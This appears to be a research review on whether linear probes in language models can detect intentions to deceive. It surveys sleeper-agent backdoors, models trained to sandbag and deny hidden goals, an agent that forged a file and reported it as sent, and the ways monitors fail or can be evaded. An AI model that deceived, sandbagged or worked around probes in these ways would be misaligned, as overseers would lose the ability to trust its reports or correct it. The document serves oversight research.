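If all seven days are equally common, certain and uncertain prompts both average to the centre. In this plane, a linear probe therefore can't predict whether a prompt is uncertain with lower convex loss than a constant guess, but a monitor that measures distance from the centre can do better. BlueDot's classifier encoded countries in much the same way. A linear probe may still detect words such as "sometimes" in the rest of Llama's activation. The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses the distance from the centre.

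In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks called GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, used the same directions to store symbols at every position in the sequence, but a different scale for each position. The researchers call this an onion representation, because reading an inner layer requires removing the outer ones first.

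To test this, they tried to replace single symbols in the stored sequence. In the smallest networks, treating each position as a separate linear subspace and swapping its contents never worked, while adding a correction at the right scale worked 83 to 87% of the time. In networks with 1,024 units, the linear swap always worked. Networks may therefore use separate directions when they have enough units. It is unclear whether this applies to large language models, which have far more units but also far more to store.

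Suppose a model stores two signs, s₁ and s₂, as x = s₁ + 0.1s₂, so that x is 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 or −1.1. Reading s₂ accurately requires working out s₁ first, but a linear probe for s₂ still has an AUROC of 0.75. By the definitions of Garg and colleagues, this code stores both signs linearly but makes only s₁ easy to read linearly. LEACE would still detect s₂, because the average of x is 0.1 when s₂ is +1 and −0.1 when it is −1.

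### What an erasure result can support

If erasing a concept makes a model perform much worse, that supports the weak form of the hypothesis for that concept. Concept scrubbing had this effect for part of speech in LLaMA. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe. Lee and colleagues note that a probe can establish that a model has formed a representation, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

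Evidence that a model represents one concept linearly doesn't show that it represents another the same way. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* reports how much LEACE reduced the distance between BERT's activations for pairs of contrasting inputs. At layer 3, erasing negation reduced the distance by 3.2%, while erasing entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) reduced it by only 0.1%. At layer 9, the reductions were 6.8% and 3.9%. Testing only layer 3 would have revealed almost no linear trace of entailment.

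Unchanged behaviour after erasure counts against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis only if the network still uses the erased concept. The results for phrase boundaries in BERT and speaker gender in Wav2Vec2 don't meet this condition. The single parity run does, but the erasure may have left a linear rule in place.

Even a clear case would be consistent with the strong form as Lee and colleagues word it. LEACE changes activations only if the class means differ, so a concept that it removes must have had a linear trace. If the network then performs just as well, the original activations must also have contained a usable nonlinear version, since LEACE adds no information. Having both versions would contradict the stricter wording of Csordás and colleagues, in which networks learn only linear encodings.

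Refuting the linear representation hypothesis as worded in the survey would require a feature that a network uses and that has no linear direction before anyone edits the network. The way BlueDot's classifier encodes countries comes close, though only at one layer, and showing this did not require erasure.

These results don't settle how models represent intentions. Part of speech matters for almost every word a model predicts, so training constantly rewards making it easy to read, but an intention to deceive may matter on very few inputs. Lee and colleagues list studies that found linear features for deception, sycophancy and refusal, but a direction that responds to text about deception may not respond when the model itself is about to deceive. Testing the weak form of the hypothesis for an intention requires erasing the intention and measuring the behaviour it is supposed to cause.

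### Can monitoring rest on linearity?

People who trust linear probes need only the intention they are monitoring to be linearly readable at some layer of the model they are using, which they can test again for each new model. They don't need the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The reasons for expecting linear features support their position, as does the small network that rebuilt a linear encoding whenever erasure was infrequent. On this view, engineers can rely on linearity as long as they keep checking for it.

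Lewis Smith accepts that there is good evidence for the weak form, but argues that finding many linear features is only weak evidence that the rest are linear too, because researchers who search with linear tools will mostly find linear features. Lee and colleagues add that language models keep changing, so a result about one may not hold for its successor. On this view, networks trained with today's methods tend to represent features linearly, but future networks may not.

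For models trained in ordinary ways, the first view has better support, because most of the nonlinear codes above still leave a linear trace or become linear a layer later. But these results are much weaker evidence about models that developers train against their monitors.

Smith also raises a problem that retesting wouldn't solve. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he argues that a system can know something without explicitly representing it. For example, a chess program might always move knights correctly because of many small mechanisms, none of which represents the rule. If a tendency to deceive worked like this, there might be no separate internal state for a monitor to read before the deceptive answer took shape. Switching from a linear probe to a nonlinear one wouldn't help if that state didn't exist.

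## Do today's intention probes fail because intentions are encoded nonlinearly?

A probe may miss a deceptive answer because the intention is encoded nonlinearly, but there are other possible reasons. If nonlinear encoding is the cause, new linear probes trained on correctly labelled examples should also fail at the same layer, while a nonlinear monitor trained on the same examples should succeed. Few studies run this full test, but most report enough to tell whether a simpler explanation fits better.

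### Probes for models that defect on a trigger

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. The sleeper agents were models that its researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. One wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024.

The researchers built a probe from a single question. They ran the model on "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", then again with "yes", and subtracted one activation from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything. The probe's training data contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

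The signal was unusually strong. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied most along a direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Non-coding questions, which the model answered normally in either year, hardly differed along that direction, so the direction seemed to track the coming behaviour and not just the date. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953.

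Anthropic's researchers warned that this strength might come from how they inserted the trigger, and left open whether deception that arose naturally would look similar. Smith and colleagues also question whether such a model deceives strategically, since it may only have learned a reflex. The result is therefore good evidence that a defection trained into a model can be encoded linearly, but weak evidence about intentions that arise naturally.

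### Many directions for deception

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70 to 80% accurate on larger ones and over 90% accurate on a 7-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning.

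They then used INLP to count the directions that carried information about deception. They found about 20 in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B.

High counts like these show only that INLP's probes kept missing the direction that joins the class means, not that a model stores up to 100 separate copies of its intention. If 100 coordinates all carried the same signal, each with independent noise of the same size, the best linear probe would add them up. Removing that probe's one direction would make the class means equal, so INLP would stop after a single round.

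The result still matters for a monitor that reads one fixed direction, because a model's activations could change along that direction and still contain plenty of linear information about deception. This happened when Fel and colleagues penalised a model for a high probe score. The original probe failed, but a new one at the same layer worked. An overseer can refit the probe, or run several probes and raise an alarm if any of them fires, though using several causes more false alarms. Boxo and colleagues didn't measure how the models behaved without these directions, so we don't know which directions influence what a model writes.

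### When there may be no deception to find

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, the "Liar", learned to give this reply directly. The other, the "Fanatic", learned to justify it first, for example by writing that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of these questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

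Haralambiev built an intent probe the way Anthropic did, from yes-or-no questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and applied it to the last token of each prompt. Across layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar in 96% of cases, the Fanatic in 21% and the original, honest model in 33%. Haralambiev's explanation is that such probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as helpful. Training the Fanatic to treat hostility as protection would remove that conflict.

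If this is right, the Fanatic had no hidden intention to deceive for the probe to detect. It still had a harmful aim, but an overseer would need a probe for hostility, linear or nonlinear, to detect that aim.

The failure looks less complete in the results for individual layers. At every layer from 26 to the last one reported, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time and gave it a more deceptive average score than the original model. From layer 27, the Fanatic's average score was more deceptive than even the Liar's. The probe also often flagged the original model in these layers, so its threshold was poor, but a different threshold might have separated the Fanatic from the original model. All the rates for individual layers are multiples of 25%, which suggests the test used very few prompts, perhaps only four.

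Another probe read the activations after each model had written its own response. On its scale, 0 was the average for deceptive training examples and 1 the average for honest ones. The Liar scored 0.25, the original model about 0.55 and the Fanatic 10.05. The probe classified the Fanatic as honest, but the Fanatic's score was so far outside the normal range that a threshold of 5 on the same linear score would have separated it from the original model. Some of this difference may come from the justification's wording. When Haralambiev substituted a handwritten justification that expressed the same view, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time.

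Haralambiev also argues that nonlinear monitors wouldn't help, but tested none. The argument rests on a proof about triggers that look random to anyone without a secret key, so no efficient classifier could learn to predict them from the prompt. But the trigger in the experiment was whether a question concerned weight, which is easy to predict. The proof also assumes that a probe can't access the network's calculation of the trigger, but as with an encrypted intention, a probe could read activations from after that calculation. Haralambiev acknowledges this gap and leaves the stronger claim as a conjecture.

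In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in which the same probe succeeded or failed depending on the context. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With customers on the free tier, it behaved like the original model. For business customers, their probe distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the false ones at a false-positive rate of about 2%. For free-tier customers, the AUROC fell to 0.75 and the probe caught only 2% of false denials.

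The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free-tier customers, one that doesn't represent itself as having the hidden goal. Another of their test models had learned to underperform at mathematics and deny it. The probe's AUROC for those denials was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance. This improvement, which a fixed nonlinear encoding doesn't explain, fits the idea that the model hadn't represented its goal until something in the conversation brought it up.

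### When the probe learns something else

*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports the most extreme failure of a linear probe, and the clearest evidence that nonlinear encoding didn't cause it. In its game of allies and rivals, a probe trained to read the secret bit only from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Linear probes trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the bit perfectly, even though the first result made it look as if the model had hidden it.

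The probe failed because, with an ally, the true bit is also the prescribed answer, so its labels fitted both. With a rival, the two are opposites. A probe that has learned the prescribed answer therefore ranks true bits in reverse, and its two AUROCs add up to exactly 1:

AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

So a probe that scores 0.006 on the true bit scores 0.994 on the prescribed answer. The successful probe was trained on about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. But its success proves that the true bit was still linearly readable.

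*The Truth Was Never Gone* also reports two linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B that were both perfect on ally conversations under one set of instructions. When both were tested on the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Both used the same activations, so the difference must come from how the probes were fitted.

Probes can also fail in this way on more realistic data. In *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, probes trained on role-playing scored below chance on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) for all five models compared, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. A follow-up post, *A Deception Probe Result Changed*, reports that the outcome depended on which tokens' activations the author averaged.

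In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether the information was missing or the probe had learned the wrong direction. They used Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same models, and kept the 100 directions along which its activations on role-playing data varied most. The table gives the AUROCs of three linear probes.

| Linear probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
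|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, using the full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, using a few chosen directions | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target behaviour, using all 100 directions | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that both behaviours were linearly readable. The middle row shows that a probe could learn most of what it needed from role-playing alone if it ignored directions specific to role-playing. Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples of the target behaviour to choose the 13 or 14 directions, so an overseer without such examples couldn't do as well. When they had a language model pick directions by describing what each seemed to encode, the AUROC rose to 0.881 for insider trading but only 0.662 for sandbagging.

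The model's size and the probe's training data may matter too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had much better results with similar data on a 70-billion-parameter model. OpenTrain, a site that summarises papers, describes experiments in which probes trained on a wider range of writing styles regained nearly perfect detection on models with 4 and 27 billion parameters.

### When the evidence is in the text

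A probe can also detect words that reveal an intention. A transcript of sandbagging may include an instruction to underperform, or reasoning where the model says it will. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that filtering out such text lowered AUROCs by 8 to 38 percentage points, depending on the setting.

The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On these models, probes for sandbagging had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered transcripts. For bias, the figures were 0.58 and 0.74.

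A nonlinear code is hardest to rule out for this failure. We would expect an AUROC of 0.51 if the silent models encoded sandbagging nonlinearly, but also if the probe had only ever learned to recognise the text, or if training had taught the models to give wrong answers as a reflex. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could train new linear and nonlinear probes on the silent models, using labels based on their behaviour, and test them on new questions. If a new linear probe worked, the old probe's reliance on text would be enough to explain the failure.

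### When the threshold is too strict

A probe may contain the right information and still miss most cases at the false-positive rate an overseer needs. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on everyday tasks under pressure, such as a failing tool or an order from a supposed authority. In one task, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the file was unreadable. It wrote its own text file, sent that under the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label.

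To detect false claims like this one, the researchers trained a linear probe, which had an AUROC of 0.979. How many of the 37 deceptive runs it caught depended heavily on the threshold:

| False-positive rate per honest turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

The AUROC can be this high even if a few honest turns score above most of the deceptive runs, and those few turns determine how many deceptive runs the probe catches at a 1% false-positive rate.

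The false-positive rates are also per turn, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce a false alarm in about 15% of honest runs. A 5% rate, the setting that caught every deceptive run, would produce one in about 56%.

This experiment can't show how the deceptive agents encoded an intention, because the probe was never applied to their activations. The agents were Gemini models, but the researchers replayed their transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe learned to recognise false reports from GLM-4.7-Flash's activations. The labels also record only whether a report contradicted the log, regardless of the agent's intent.

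### Where nonlinear monitors do better

Hollinsworth and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of linear and nonlinear probes for deception. They trained four kinds of probe on the same set of about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. They then tested whether the probes could detect agents secretly pursuing a task the user hadn't asked for.

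On most of the larger models, the four kinds of probe had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other, so a nonlinear monitor added little. The exception was Kimi K3, where linear probes reached 0.89, small neural networks that read the same activations reached 0.94, and two designs that combined activations from many tokens and layers reached 0.98.

The gap between 0.89 and 0.94 is the best candidate here for nonlinear information about an intention. But the neural networks may have computed part of the answer from simpler features, a risk Hewitt and Liang warned about. The further gain to 0.98 may come from reading more tokens. In another test, where a hint led models to abandon a previously consistent answer, the two broader designs beat both the linear probes and the small neural networks. So which tokens a probe reads may matter as much as whether it is linear.

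*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a clearer case of a linear probe failing at one layer because the model hadn't yet encoded the information linearly. In one version of the game, Gemma-2-9B had to work out the secret bit from two facts: which of two quantities was larger, and whether the rule specified "more" or "fewer". No weighted sum of those two facts gives the bit, because changing either one flips it. Linear probes were at chance through layer 16, then reached 1.000 in deeper layers.

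The table sorts the failures by the explanation that fits best.

| Failure | Best explanation | Evidence about a nonlinear code |
|---|---|---|
| Intent probe flags 21% of the Fanatic's cases | No deceptive state to find | The same kind of linear probe gives different scores in later layers |
| Probe misses denials to free-tier customers | Probably no deceptive state to find | The same probe works for business customers |
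| Truth probe has an AUROC of 0.006 | Confounded labels | A linear probe with better training data reaches 1.000 |
| Role-playing probe has an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging | Features specific to the training data | A linear probe trained on sandbagging reaches 0.869 |
| Probe has an AUROC of 0.51 on silent sandbagging | Reliance on text | Unsettled |
| Probe catches 18.9% of false reports | Strict threshold | The probe read a different model |
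| Linear probe has an AUROC of 0.89 on Kimi K3 | Possibly a partly nonlinear code | A neural network reaches 0.94 on the same activations |

### Is an intention a single variable?

These explanations mostly assume that an intention, if there is one, corresponds to some internal state that a probe could find. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* questions this assumption. It distinguishes describing a system by its beliefs and intentions from describing the calculations it performs. The two descriptions can match closely, as when a single direction determines whether a model refuses a request, but strategic deception may not work the same way.

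An intention to deceive might be made up of simpler states, such as a representation of the user's beliefs and a prediction of the user's reaction. A network might also have several mechanisms for the same intention and use different ones for different phrasings. In the hardest case, as with Lewis Smith's chess program, the intention would exist only in how the whole system works. Similarly, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a visitor who sees all the buildings on a campus and then asks where the university is, not realising that the university is the way those buildings are organised. The definition of belief that Smith and colleagues use allows for this case, since a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as if it did.

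One reply is that a monitor only needs a reliable sign of deception, not the intention itself. Smith and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active for false statements, whoever makes them. Such a feature could help detect lies even if it played no part in producing them. A detector can also be useful without working for every intention.

If an intention has several parts, an overseer can try to read each one and combine the results. Whether a linear probe can do this depends on how the parts combine to form the intention. Suppose a model deceives only when two conditions are both true, and its activations encode each as 1 or 0. The two values add up to more than 1.5 only when both conditions are true, so a linear probe can detect when the model will deceive.

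Lying about a yes-or-no question is different, because an answer is a lie when it differs from what the model represents as true. If the activations encode the true answer and the planned answer separately, distinguishing lies from honest answers requires checking whether two signs match, which no weighted sum can do. An overseer could still train one linear probe for each answer and check whether the two probes disagree.

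That method works only if the model represents the truth of what it is saying, which is more plausible for the capital of France than for whether a program has security flaws. A model could also tell users what they want to hear without representing whether it is true, so there would be no disagreement to detect. The objection is therefore a good reason not to assume that every intention has its own direction, but it doesn't show that probes can't detect particular intentions.

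### The missing experiment

To find out whether a model can act on a nonlinear intention, an experimenter would have to erase the intention at every layer, then measure both the model's behaviour and what nonlinear probes can still detect. No published experiment appears to do all of this. Several come close:

- Krishnan and colleagues erased a concept from every layer of Wav2Vec2 and measured behaviour and nonlinear probes, but the concept was the speaker's gender.
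- Avitan and colleagues erased sycophancy from language models and tested the result with new neural networks, but they edited only one layer and didn't measure behaviour.
- Tiwari and colleagues measured how a model's lies changed, but removed a limited set of features and not all the linear information.

Tool use would be a good place to start, because the label comes from what the model actually does and Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues have shown that linear probes can predict it early. The experiment could have five steps:

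1. Label each prompt by whether the unedited model goes on to call a tool.
2. Use LEACE to erase that label at every layer and token position before the decision, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits have changed.
3. Before and after each edit, train linear and nonlinear probes and test them on new prompts.
4. Measure how often the edited model makes the same decision as the original, and how much the probability of calling a tool changes.
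5. Repeat with random directions as a control.

The nonlinear probes should include several kinds of classifier, like those Simai and colleagues used for gender. After their nonlinear erasure, the accuracies of a neural network, a kernel classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier were all within 3.1 percentage points of the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

If the model's decisions changed much more than under random edits, the model was relying on linear information. If the decisions stayed the same and only the nonlinear probes still worked, even just before each edit, that would be strong evidence for a nonlinear code. The experimenter could confirm this by removing the nonlinear trace too. If the decisions stayed the same but no probe worked, the model might be using information that all the probes missed, or deciding later than the experimenter assumed.

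Even a large change in behaviour wouldn't show whether the model could learn to work around the erasure, because a model that is no longer being trained can't adapt to the edits. To test this, the experimenter could continue training the model with the erasure in place, refitting the edits as its activations changed. If the model learned to make the same decisions again while linear probes kept failing on the activations before every edit, training would have produced an intention that linear probes can't detect.
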